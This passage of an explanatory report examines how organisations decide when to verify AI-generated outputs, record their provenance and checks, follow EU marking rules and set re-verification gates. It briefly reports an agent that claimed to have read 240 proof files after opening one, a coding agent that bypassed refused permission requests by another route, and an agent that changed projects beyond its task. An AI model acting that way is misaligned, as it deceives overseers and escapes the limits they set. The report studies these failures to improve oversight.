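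The rule goes back to a curve in Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, based on large 1970s systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the later citations and found that nearly all led back to that book or related work. They identified nine sources based on real project data, including the four used for the curve. The individual data points from those four were never published. One table that other writers had cited as evidence listed nine supposed studies, but only Boehm's used real data, and some of the others were made-up examples.

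Menzies and colleagues then tested the rule on 171 software projects run between 2006 and 2014. Developers had logged their working time to the minute and recorded the phases in which each defect entered and was removed. The researchers calculated the average time per defect for each removal task, then compared early and late removals of defects that had entered in the same phase. Coding errors took a median of 10 minutes each to resolve in code review and 13 in system testing. For requirements errors, the median rose from 13 minutes in requirements review to 24 in system testing. Only one of the late removals they compared took significantly longer, at three times the early figure, and none came near a hundredfold increase.

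These results refute the claim that late fixes always cost far more, but they don't show what happens when somebody reuses an output a year later, because the data stop before delivery. The researchers reply that Boehm's curve rises steeply before delivery too, so a large effect should already have shown up. That is a good argument against the curve, but it doesn't establish what a fix costs in live use. The median project lasted about two months and had a team of six, whose members were probably still around when a defect was found. All the teams followed a disciplined process developed at the institute where two of the researchers worked, and the analysis ignored how serious each defect was. The researchers say the effect may persist in very large or architecturally complex systems.

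In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared about 7,000 defects found after release with as many found before it, all from open-source projects. The median time to close an issue was 14 days for defects found before release, compared with 25 days in C and C++ projects and 28 days in Java projects for those found after. The number of people involved hardly changed, so the researchers suggested that the difficulty lies in reconstructing the context. But these are calendar days, which include time spent waiting in a queue. Defects that escape testing may also be harder to fix whenever they are found, so the comparison doesn't show that fixing the same defect earlier would have taken half as long.

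Other accounts describe conditions that make late fixes expensive. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) reports higher removal costs in later test phases, and notes that a failed test shows only that something is wrong, so someone still has to find the cause. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) compares Boehm's figures with those of Menzies and colleagues, and suggests that costs increase most once an error has become part of the architecture, contracts or deployed data. It presents this as a judgement, not a measured result. An error in the customer table would already be part of the deployed data, because correcting the script doesn't correct the four million records it has already rewritten.

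The retailer can also work out how much more late repairs would have to cost than early ones to change its decision. Suppose an early repair costs £100, and the retailer repairs every serious defect it finds. At t = 0.9, if late repairs cost five times as much, checking at promotion costs £146.30 per output and doing both costs £165.18. If late repairs cost 100 times as much, checking at promotion costs £180.50 and doing both costs £178. The break-even ratio is about 89, or about 29 if an early repair costs £1,000. It is this high because most early repairs are made to outputs that nobody will promote. Whether late repairs cost twice or five times as much therefore doesn't affect the choice here, but t falling from 0.9 to 0.8 would.

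### Choosing which outputs to check

An organisation can use different policies for different outputs. In decision theory, the most a check can be worth is called the value of information. This is the expected loss from the best decision without the check, minus the expected loss from deciding after seeing the result. If every possible result would lead to the same decision, the check is worth nothing, however uncertain people are about the output.

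Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, apply this to an image-recognition model that looks for flaws in X-ray pictures of welds. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a British safety principle under which efforts to reduce a risk should stop when their cost becomes disproportionate to the benefit. The paper compares using the model alone, paying a human inspector £350 per picture, and sending the inspector only the model's most serious alarms. For 100 pictures of welds with one type of flaw, lack of penetration, more testing of the model was worth at most £5,107, because the options had similar expected costs and better knowledge of the model's reliability could change which was best. For welds with no flaw, more testing was worth nothing because it wasn't expected to change the choice. The paper also notes that even an unreliable model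 poses no risk beyond its development cost while nobody uses its outputs, which is the simplest argument for waiting until reuse to check.

For the retailer's script, a perfect check at promotion is worth at most e·L, or £10,000, if the colleague would otherwise run the script unchecked. A perfect check at creation is worth at most £500 if no later check is planned, because the script has only a one-in-20 chance of being promoted. If reuse would gain the retailer only £2,000, the script's 90% chance of being sound is below the acceptance threshold, so the colleague should not run it unchecked. A perfect check at promotion would then be worth at most £1,800, because there is a 90% chance that it would let the retailer gain the £2,000.

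AI models are not reliable at making this choice. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), models could pay to test one of two collaborators before starting a task. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios, and in 17 of them neither available test would have reduced later costs even if it had been free. In one scenario, a test gave useful information but cost more than it was worth, and six of the seven models paid for it. One of the six saw a successful trial and then made good decisions, so its final result gave no sign that the test had been a waste. An organisation that judges its checks by how well projects turn out could also fail to notice wasteful ones.

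Several schemes are designed to focus checking effort where it matters most. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) discusses one in which a weak checker accepts outputs that score above an upper threshold and rejects those below a lower one. Only the outputs in between go to a more demanding check. The retailer could scan every generated script automatically this way and have its programmers review only the doubtful ones, but scripts with faults the weak checker can't detect could still be accepted without their review.

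*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulated people who accept, verify or discard each answer depending on the stakes, their trust in the source and their remaining effort. They verified 34.5% of items, compared with 70.2% when effort was unlimited. Verifying less raised the rate of serious mistakes by about four percentage points. The stakes and the reliability of the checks were assumed, so the simulation illustrates the trade-off but doesn't measure how real people handle it.

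Timing can matter more than the number of checks even within a single task. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested a coding agent that could stop at chosen steps to have alternative actions compared. The agent solved 76.6% of tasks when checked only as it was finishing (4% of steps) and 75.0% when checked every fifth step (21% of steps). The difference is small, but the better result came from about a fifth as many checks. This fits the idea of checking shortly before a commitment, though an agent finishing a task differs greatly from a colleague reusing a script after a year.

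### A cheap middle course

The analyst could also put off the check but keep the prompt, the test file, any tests she ran and the sources behind the output, to make checking easier later. If this costs £2 per script and cuts the cost of the late check from £100 to £40, it saves an average of £2.70 per output at t = 0.9, so it is barely worth doing for the labour savings alone. The larger benefit is that the late check can find more errors. If the catch rate would drop from 80% to 60% without the material, keeping it is worth another £90 per output.

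Ma makes a similar proposal for research. An author knows which evidence and assumptions support each claim, but a paper turns this structure into prose, so every later checker has to reconstruct it. Ma's "blueprints" would record it once, as a graph of claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions. He has built a prototype, and he acknowledges that breaking an argument into these parts takes expert judgement. Making a full blueprint for every draft would waste effort on drafts that nobody reuses, so saving the raw materials automatically is the better default for outputs that are unlikely to be reused for higher stakes.

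Some habits that help later checkers take little extra effort because they already help with the first use. In the survey by Jahan and colleagues, 35.0% of developers said they wrote additional tests when validating AI-generated code, and anyone who saves those tests can rerun them before reusing the code for higher stakes. Three of the 20 people interviewed kept each AI-generated change small so that they could review it more easily, which would also help a later reader.

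Saved prompts and tests don't help if nobody notices that an output is being reused for higher stakes. At t = 0.6, adding the early check would still save the retailer £60 per output, no matter how carefully the analyst had filed hers.

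## Recording origin and what was checked

Someone who finds the supplier briefing a year later needs to know where it came from and how far anyone has checked it. A *provenance record* is data kept with an output about where it came from and what went into it. *Verification status* is the record of what somebody checked, how, when and for which use. An "AI-generated" label is part of the provenance record. It doesn't show whether anyone checked the briefing's claims against a source, and a document without the label may be just as unreliable.

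Celik and Al-Hashimi's scheme for research projects marks a researcher's contribution with a circle and an AI system's with a square, and separately records whether anyone has checked it. They argue that a claim isn't necessarily reliable just because a researcher proposed it, and that an AI-generated claim may become reliable after independent examination. They treat citations the same way, so attaching a paper to a claim establishes nothing until someone has read the paper and found the evidence in it.

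The generated version is sometimes better. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations. One practitioner trusted computer-generated depth data more than outdoor measurements, because the measurements were unreliable. Others were wary of generated data, and one called AI-written text "silver data" at best.

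Origin is still worth recording because it helps people decide what to check. Another participant in the same study pointed out that synthetic examples made from a few real ones cluster around those few, so the dataset looks larger without covering the borderline cases. Checking that each example is realistic would not reveal this gap, but someone who knows how the examples were made would know to look for it. Knowing the origin also helps in choosing a checker, since models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes.

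### A minimal record

Here is a record for the supplier briefing, with invented entries, as it might look three months after the analyst's five checks:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Briefing 0412, version 1, with a hash of the file |
| Model and version | Name and dated version of the model, with its settings |
| Inputs | The prompt, the supplier's 2025 annual report and two news articles, with saved copies |
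| Items checked | Claims 3, 11, 18, 27 and 36 of 40, picked at random; all true |
| Method | Compared each claim with the annual report or the company register |
| Checker | The analyst, by name, without AI help |
| Date of check | 9 March 2026 |
| Cleared use | Background for a first phone call |
| Known gaps | 35 claims unchecked; nobody has looked for confidential prices |
| Dependents | Purchasing's comparison of suppliers, added 2 June 2026 |

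The first three fields describe origin, and the rest, except the last, describe verification. A *hash* is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the code, so the purchasing department can confirm that it has the version the analyst checked.

A model's version is easy to record badly. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, audited their own pipeline for producing synthetic Japanese speech about handovers between care workers. All 113 recordings they reviewed had linked transcripts, notes and lists of facts, but they could not fully reconstruct how the recordings were made. They had logged the generating models under names that the supplier can redirect to a newer model, instead of under dated versions. Individual clips had no record of which versions of the speech software and code produced them, and one prompt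 used for checking had no version number.

Nobody can recover such details later by studying the output. Chang and Zhu describe two histories that leave identical files. In one, a source document produced the item, while in the other, somebody attached the source afterwards as a label. Unless someone recorded which kind of link it is, no analysis of the files can distinguish them. So for the briefing, "inputs" should mean the documents the model received, not documents somebody later found to support the briefing.

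Listing the claims checked lets the purchasing department check the other 22 instead of all 27. Recording the method also helps, because the word "reviewed" or a single "quality" column can hide very different kinds of checking. In Chang and Zhu's pipeline, an automatic alert flagged possible mismatches between speech and text, but nobody had measured its accuracy. Reviewers rated the realism of the recordings, not of the notes paired with them. They also went through 12 notes for corrections and changed eight, which someone might read as a 67% error rate. Chang and Zhu warn against using those corrections to estimate how common errors are, because people had selected what to review and only one person rated each note.

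If a model did the checking, the record should include its name and version. One engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that his team trains a model on its labelled data, then uses the model to find labels that look wrong. This catches mistakes that people have no time to find, but the model may miss mistakes that recur in the labels it learned from, so later users need to know that the check worked this way.

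A blank under "known gaps" could mean there were none or that nobody looked. Chang and Zhu show which parts are missing instead of filling in a default, and doing the same would help here. The entry on confidential prices stops someone from treating an accuracy check as permission to publish.

The list of dependents is the hardest part to keep current, because the analyst may not know who has used her briefing. This is easier if every new document lists its inputs, because a search for "Briefing 0412" then finds everything built on it. Someone also has to be responsible for that search. Gopinath and colleagues heard from practitioners whose teams each owned a data source, a model or a check, but nobody owned the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. A plain list is enough for most outputs, though a research programme may need a fuller map of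 which claims rest on which others.

Software can fill in most of the origin fields when it creates the output. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest that AI agents could also link claims to sources and record dates, but want human experts to determine the verification status. If an agent records that all claims were checked, someone still has to verify that record.

### What existing standards carry

Several technical standards cover parts of this record. Most were designed to trace origin or detect tampering, so they provide few ways to record what someone checked and for which use.

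W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes things, the activities that produced them, and the people or software responsible. It can record that a model generated the briefing from the annual report at the analyst's request. An organisation could add the analyst's check as another activity, but would have to define its own terms for the check's result and the uses the briefing was cleared for.

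For software, in-toto provides a format for attestations, which are signed statements about a file identified by its hash. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, defines the attestation that a build service issues when it turns source code into a finished program. This attestation identifies the build service, the source code and the other components. It helps to show that nobody swapped the program for another one, but the source code could still be wrong. The in-toto format also has a type of attestation for test results, and SLSA has one for recording that a program met a stated policy. These come closest to verification status, although a reader must still look up what the tests or the policy covered. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true.

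Most programmers keep the history of their code in Git, which lets them add *trailers*, lines such as "Reviewed-by" or "Tested-by", at the end of the message describing a change. Some coding assistants add a "Co-authored-by" line naming the model. Trailers take almost no effort to add, but Git doesn't check whether they are true, and a "Tested-by" line records who tested the change but not which tests they ran. Researchers who search for these lines to study AI-written code will miss any unlabelled code.

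C2PA content credentials are signed records attached mainly to images, video and audio. They can list the tool that made a file, later edits, and the files that went into it. They don't establish that a picture's caption is accurate. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, believes that the EU's AI Office is encouraging publishers who want to describe their content in more detail to do so in these credentials. A publisher could also use them to record what its editors checked.

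Version 3 of SPDX, a standard for listing the components of software, has fields for AI models and datasets, including a model's training and limitations and a dataset's intended use and known biases. These fields suit shared models and datasets better than a single briefing. A supplier can also intend a dataset for medical research without anyone having checked that it is good enough for that use.

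The retailer could therefore use these formats for the origin fields and keep its own short form for the rest. The short form matters more for code than for images because the most prominent legal rule on marking AI outputs does not cover code.

### The marking duty in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their outputs in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. That transition period is over, as the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms.

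The European Commission (2026) explains in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* that the marking and detection duty concerns how content came into being and its "artificial origin". Providers don't have to keep a full history of where the content came from and how it changed, or record whether anyone checked it.

Many of the outputs people reuse are exempt from the marking duty. The Commission excludes source code, including comments that are an integral part of it, database queries, configuration files and messages sent only between machines. So the provider had no duty to mark the analyst's cleaning script, however dangerous it might be to run on the customer table. Some strictly technical material for internal company use is also exempt. The supplier briefing dates from before the duty applied. If a general-purpose chatbot wrote a similar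 briefing today, its provider would have to mark the text, but the mark would be the same whether the analyst checked all 40 claims or none.

A separate rule in Article 50(4) does take checking into account. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission sets fact-checking as the minimum for this review, so a spell-check or an automated review isn't enough. If somebody uses AI to make a substantive change after the review, the exemption no longer applies. It makes sense to treat any check this way, because a check covers only the version that the checker saw. But because publishers may leave the label off checked text, a reader who finds no label can't tell whether an editor checked the text, a person wrote it, or the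 publisher ignored the rule.

The European Commission supports a voluntary code of practice to help providers comply, and lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), from another law firm, Loyens & Loeff, says that the Commission and the EU's AI Board have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that choose another method have to show that it meets the legal requirements.

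### How status passes to derived work

Suppose the purchasing department asks a model to combine the supplier briefing with two other documents into a report on whether to sign the contract. Nobody has checked the report itself, but some of its contents have passed checks. The department needs a rule for how far those earlier checks apply to the report.

Kenneth Biba described a suitable rule in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE Corporation, 1977). He wanted to stop untrustworthy data from corrupting trustworthy files. In one version of his model, files and running programs have integrity levels, and a program that reads a lower-integrity file drops to that file's level and can no longer change anything above it. Adapted to AI outputs, this becomes the *minimum rule*, under which a product can't be cleared for higher stakes than any of its inputs.

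The retailer might use four levels: 0 for unchecked, 1 for background, 2 for internal planning and 3 for signing contracts. The report has these inputs:

| Input | Cleared use | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of delivery times | Signing contracts | 3 |
| Forecast of prices | Internal planning | 2 |
| Supplier briefing | Background for a phone call | 1 |

The minimum of 3, 2 and 1 is 1, so the report can serve only as background. If the analyst checks 22 more claims and all of them are true, the briefing rises to level 3 and the report's limit rises to 2, because the forecast is then the weakest input. The purchasing department could check the forecast to the same standard or take it out of the report.

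It could also leave the inputs as they are and check the finished report. In this explicit approval step, a named checker compares the statements that matter for the contract with the original evidence and records the result. If the checker recalculates the price comparison from signed quotations, it no longer matters much that the forecast was cleared only for planning. The approval raises the report's level but not the forecast's, because the forecast could contain errors in parts that the report didn't use.

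Celik and Al-Hashimi allow work through a gate with checks unfinished if someone accountable signs to accept the risk. A manager might sign for a report checked only to level 1 because a supplier's offer expires that night. The report stays at level 1 because nobody has learned anything new about it. If the record showed level 3, the next person to use the report would think it had passed checks that nobody had done.

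Even with three inputs at level 3, the minimum rule sets only an upper limit on the report's level. Suppose each input has a 10/11 chance of being sound, which is the acceptance threshold for the contract. If errors are independent and one bad input would spoil the report, the report has only a 75% chance of being sound. To raise that to 10/11, each input would need about a 96.9% chance of being sound. For the briefing, this means checking 33 of the 40 claims instead of 27. The model that combined the documents may also have added mistakes, so somebody has to check the combination before the report can reach level 3.

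The levels also need to refer to the same property. A briefing might be at level 3 for accuracy and level 0 for confidentiality, and averaging the two or picking the higher one would be meaningless. The retailer should apply the rule separately to each property that matters for the new use.

#### Does everything end up unchecked?

One objection is that almost every document relies on something nobody has checked. If each of a report's 20 inputs independently had a 90% chance of being cleared for the use in question, the chance that all of them were cleared would be only about 12%. In the version of Biba's model described above, a program's level can only fall as it reads more files. Staff who see "unchecked" on nearly everything will probably stop paying attention to the label.

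The objection is a good reason not to apply the rule to everything an author read. The rule should cover only inputs that could change the decision. An unchecked paragraph on the supplier's history needn't hold back the contract if nobody relies on it, though someone has to judge that and could be wrong. Approval steps also keep the decline from continuing indefinitely, because later documents can start from the approved report instead of inheriting the status of all its sources.

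"Unchecked" is also an acceptable status for most outputs. People can still use an unchecked report for background reading. The status becomes inconvenient when someone wants to rely on the report for a contract, but then the inconvenience is justified. If the same weak input holds back ten reports, there is good reason to check that input first. The rule would fail if people approved reports only to clear the warning, so an approval should raise the level only if it lists what was checked.

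### How records fail

An accurate record can still be missing or misleading by the time somebody needs it. The simplest cause is copying. If the analyst's colleague pastes three paragraphs of the briefing into an email, the record stays with the original file. Image files can also lose the information stored in them. The legal news site Mondaq notes that copying, reformatting or re-uploading content can remove its metadata, which is why providers are also expected to put invisible watermarks in the content itself.

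Watermarks in text are also fragile. When several words would fit equally well, the watermarking software uses a secret key to favour some of them slightly, and a detector with the key can recognise the pattern. But according to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the new watermarking duty, the pattern practically disappears if someone rewords the text a little or translates it into another language and back. People do both for ordinary reasons.

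The code of practice addresses some of these losses. According to IPTC, signatories promise to keep existing metadata markings, as far as technically feasible, when their AI systems transform marked content. The Commission also encourages online platforms to preserve marks. Neither measure helps when a person copies a paragraph into a document by hand.

Programmers often *squash* a series of code changes into one before adding them to the main version. The trailers naming the AI model and the reviewer then disappear from the main history unless someone copies them over. Even if they are kept, they can mislead. If a reviewer read two of 12 changes, a single "Reviewed-by" line on the combined change suggests that she read all 12. Reformatting a file, even just adjusting its spacing, changes its hash, so the old record no longer matches, although the program may behave exactly as before. The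 retailer can avoid some of this by recording the new hash after each automatic reformatting and noting which tool made the change.

False entries are harder to notice than missing ones. The agent that opened one file of proofs but claimed to have read 240 would have produced a convincing verification record. People also make false entries, for example by ticking "reviewed" to meet a deadline. It helps to require evidence that a real check would produce anyway, such as the test log or the passage that supports each claim, and to repeat a few checks at random.

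Some tools leave no record that AI was used. If a programmer copies code from a chatbot's web page into her own file, Git attributes it only to her. An AI agent's stored memory can also influence its output without appearing in the prompt. One participant told Gopinath and colleagues about a coding agent that responded strangely after its memory became contaminated, and returned to normal once someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. A record of only the prompt and the model would not have shown the cause.

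These accounts explain how labels disappear but not how often. Small losses could add up quickly. If one document in five lost its label at each transfer, only 41% would still have it after four. An organisation can measure its own rate by labelling 100 documents, letting people use them normally, and checking three months later whether the copies still have their labels. Even if every copy did, the true rate of loss could be as high as about 3%.

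Until someone has measured how often AI-generated documents lose their labels, a missing label is weak evidence that a person wrote the document. If 60% of the documents in a shared folder are AI-generated and half of those have lost their labels, 43% of the unlabelled documents are AI-generated. It is safer to treat a missing origin as unknown and a missing verification status as unchecked.

With that policy, losing the whole verification record means that the purchasing department has to repeat some work, such as checking the five claims again. Losing only part of the record can be worse. If someone copies "checked" but leaves out "for a first phone call", the purchasing department may sign the contract when only five claims have been checked. On Ariane 5, people knew that the inertial unit was qualified, but its specification left out the operating restrictions. The status should therefore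 include the cleared use, so that people copy "checked for a first phone call" as a single phrase.

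## Noticing that an output's use has changed

A record that reads "checked for a first phone call" helps the purchasing department only if somebody looks at it before signing the contract. Someone working to a deadline may not think to look, so the retailer needs to decide in advance which changes call for a fresh check. A *re-verification trigger* is an event or measured level that requires a new check before use continues. The retailer might choose these:

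| Kind | Trigger | Who or what sets it off | How people miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Deployment in a live service | The deployment software | Somebody runs the script from their own computer |
| Event | Access to new data or permissions | The system that grants access | The script runs under an account that already has access |
| Event | Publication | The editor or the publishing system | Somebody pastes the text into a page that is already public |
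| Event | Entry into a training set | The team that assembles the set | The team imports a whole folder without opening the records |
| Event | Citation in a decision paper | The paper's author | The author cites a later report that relied on the output |
| Level | Users, money handled or dependents pass a limit | A counter | Each copy has its own counter |
| Outside news | A flaw in the model that generated the output | Whoever receives the supplier's notices | The record doesn't give the model's version |
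| Outside news | A retracted source | A regular search of retraction notices | Nobody listed the sources |
| Outside news | A changed dependency | The software that installs updates | The notice never reaches the teams that rely on the dependency |
| Time | An expiry date | A calendar, or a date check when the script runs | Somebody extends the date without checking anything |

### Events and outside news

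Events are easiest to catch when software carries them out. The colleague who scheduled the cleaning script deployed it and gave it access to live data on the same day. But if he used an account that could already change the customer table, the database received no new access request to record. Broad permissions cause the same problem with AI agents. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent changed other projects too, and needed no further permission.

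Everyone may know that something has changed without realizing that it affects the output, as happened when Ariane 5 flew with Ariane 4's inertial software. Practitioners told Gopinath and colleagues that teams had collected data for one purpose and later used it for AI without anyone defining what quality the new use required. It makes sense to have the receiving team trigger a new check, since the team that made the output may never hear about its new use.

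A warning can also reach someone who can't act on it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert meant to make staff verify a patient's home medicines on admission. It also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. If the retailer's deployment software detects an unchecked script, it should send a notice to the person who wants to run it and include instructions for requesting a check.

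News from outside may mean that an old check is no longer reliable, even if the output's use hasn't changed. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The supplier updates the first system with data on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for older people. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

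Everyone whose work depends on the changed item therefore has to hear about the change. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that when someone revises an assumption, every claim that rests on it should go back for review. Anyone who built on one of the OpenAI mathematics manuscripts that were later withdrawn would need to know about the withdrawal.

### When use grows gradually

A change in use is hardest to notice when it happens gradually. Suppose a language model writes a script that works out how many umbrellas one shop should reorder, and an analyst checks it for orders of about £500 a month. Other shops start to use it, and the total value of these orders grows by 15% a month. After two years the script controls orders of about £14,300 a month, nearly 29 times the amount she checked it for.

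A rule that flags any monthly rise above 25% would never have caught this, because it compares each month with the one before. A counter has to compare the current total with the use that was cleared. Under the earlier assumptions, one script in ten has a serious defect, and a late check costs £100 and catches 80% of these defects. A new check is therefore worthwhile once a defect could lose the retailer more than £1,250. If a faulty script could waste a quarter of a month's orders, the retailer should set the limit at £5,000 of orders a month. This ignores what the analyst's first check established, so the right limit is probably somewhat higher.

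If orders grew by 15% a month, they would pass the counter's limit of £5,000 a month in the 17th month. A one-year expiry date would prompt a new check sooner, when orders had reached about £2,700 a month. But if orders grew by 40% a month, they would pass the counter's limit in the seventh month and reach about £28,000 a month by the expiry date. The retailer needs both because the counter prompts an earlier check when growth is fast, and the expiry date prompts one even if the counter misses some of the growth.

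Counters can miss a change in use. If 30 shops each copy the script, each copy may handle only £500 a month, and none will reach the limit. Searching for the file's hash will find identical copies but not edited ones. A counter can also measure the wrong thing. If it counts users, a script that runs every night for one department will count as one user, however much money passes through it.

Some uses produce little that can be counted. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its staff a general AI assistant. HR staff use it to summarise CVs, and some begin using it to compare candidates' skills and experience, without anyone deploying anything or asking for new access. An expiry date would at least make someone ask the department once a year what it now uses the assistant for.

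Expiry dates create work. If the retailer keeps 2,000 scripts and reviews each one every year, it has to do about eight reviews per working day, mostly of scripts that nobody uses. It is better to block each script from running after its expiry date, so that only scripts still in use need attention. If one in 20 is still in use, that means 100 reviews a year. The script should also warn its owner a month ahead, because a nightly job that stops without notice can do damage too.

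### Gates that block and gates that warn

A *gate* is a point that an output may pass only after the required check or a signed acceptance of the risk. A strict gate blocks any output that has no record of either, while a looser one shows a warning and lets the person continue.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable. But according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians may get into the habit of overriding alerts and then miss the ones that could prevent harm.

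*Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a stricter gate that made doctors phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned to override only 3% of the blocks. The gate avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, although that figure leaves out the time doctors spent on the phone. Part of the difference from drug alerts may be that repeating a test is seldom urgent. According to the systematic review, a drug alert that came close to blocking prescriptions altogether caused clinically important delays to treatment.

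Permission prompts for AI coding agents make the agent wait for an answer, as a strict gate would, but approving a request takes one click, so in practice a prompt can work much like a warning. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may be harmless. Their own survey of 115 practitioners is better evidence of it, since 20.6% said they approve by default and 33.6% said they have become less careful over time. One interviewee said that with three hours left before a delivery, "I'm not going to read anything."

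Reviewing the code carefully doesn't fully make up for this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code.

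Higher stakes did not reliably make people more careful. For six of the seven kinds of action, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. But in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Both results can be true, because developers of safety-critical systems may review risky requests more closely than routine ones but still less closely than other developers do. Both studies rely on self-reports.

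People also approve things they can't judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run a setup program looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the program contains. These are only reported cases, so they show how approval fails but not how often. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to let through four of the riskier kinds of action. A gate should therefore show the proposed new use next to the cleared use.

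A gate that causes too much delay encourages workarounds, such as automatic approval or running a script from a personal computer. Agents may also find workarounds. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after he refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it stopped asking and continued by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route stayed within the limits he had set.

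The retailer can estimate when blocking is worth the delay. Suppose staff would override 70% of warnings about missing checks but only 3% of blocks. These rates are only illustrative, loosely based on the hospital figures. With £100,000 at stake, the £100 late check saves a net £7,900 on average. Blocking leads to a check in an extra 67% of cases, so it is better than warning unless each delay costs more than about £5,300. With £1,000 at stake, the check costs £20 more than it saves on average, so blocking is worse than warning even if it causes no delay.

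So the retailer should block unchecked outputs at a few high-stakes points and log most other changes. Developers might accept this, since 65% of those Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted agents to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. If a use can't wait for the missing check, the manager who accepts the risk should also set a date for that check.

### Measuring how many changes people miss

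A log of triggers records only the changes in use that somebody noticed. To find the others, an auditor has to start from the uses where an error would be serious and work backwards. She lists the retailer's live services, signed contracts, published pages and training sets, then finds the AI outputs that each one relies on. For a random sample of those outputs, she compares the present use with the use each was checked for. If the use has changed, she looks for a new check and records a miss if there was none or if it came too late to prevent harm.

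Suppose she examines 200 outputs and finds that 30 lack a new check. The miss rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%. In the four-policy example, adding an early check is worthwhile only if people miss more than 16% of promotions. Since 16% lies inside the interval, she can't tell from this audit whether to add one.

If the observed rate stayed at 15%, she would need to sample about 5,200 outputs for the interval to exclude 16%. A sample of 200 would have been enough if she had found 21 or fewer misses, or 43 or more.

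The larger audit is probably not worth doing. At a miss rate of 15%, checking only at promotion is £2.50 cheaper per output than doing both checks. Even if the true rate were at either end of the interval, the wrong choice would cost only about £12.50 per output. Sorting the 30 misses by the trigger that should have caught them would be more useful. If 17 of them involved use that grew gradually, and better counters would have caught them all, the miss rate would fall to 6.5% and checking only at promotion would clearly be cheaper.

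The audit could underestimate the true miss rate, because outputs that failed badly may no longer be in use. Some AI outputs will have lost their labels, so the auditor should include files of unknown origin. She may also find few logs to work from. Wu and colleagues found that only 20% of the developers they surveyed logged or audited what their agents did. If 1% of promotions carry most of the money at stake, a sample of 200 will contain only about two of them, so she should examine all the largest uses separately.

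### Changes of purpose in EU law

Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

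Article 25 applies to AI systems, not single outputs, so neither running the cleaning script on the customer table nor signing a contract based on the supplier briefing triggers it. The retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system if it built a tool on a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants. Schnurr considers it unclear whether the HR staff who drift into comparing candidates are using the assistant for something close enough to a high-risk purpose, and the Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. He also points out that an agent may start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should.

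Two details of the law would also be useful for single outputs. The original provider must tell the new one about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, unless the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. Providers of high-risk systems can also describe expected changes in their first assessment, and changes within that plan generally don't require a new assessment. The analyst could write that her script needs no new check for files in the same format with up to 500 rows. Such a plan has limits, though. In the hospital example, Schnurr assumes that a plan covered the risk-scoring update, and the update could still disrupt the alarm system.

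The EU also has a trigger based on a measured level. A modified general-purpose model can count as new if the modification uses a third of the original model's training compute, a threshold discussed in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). This rule applies to models and doesn't cover their outputs.

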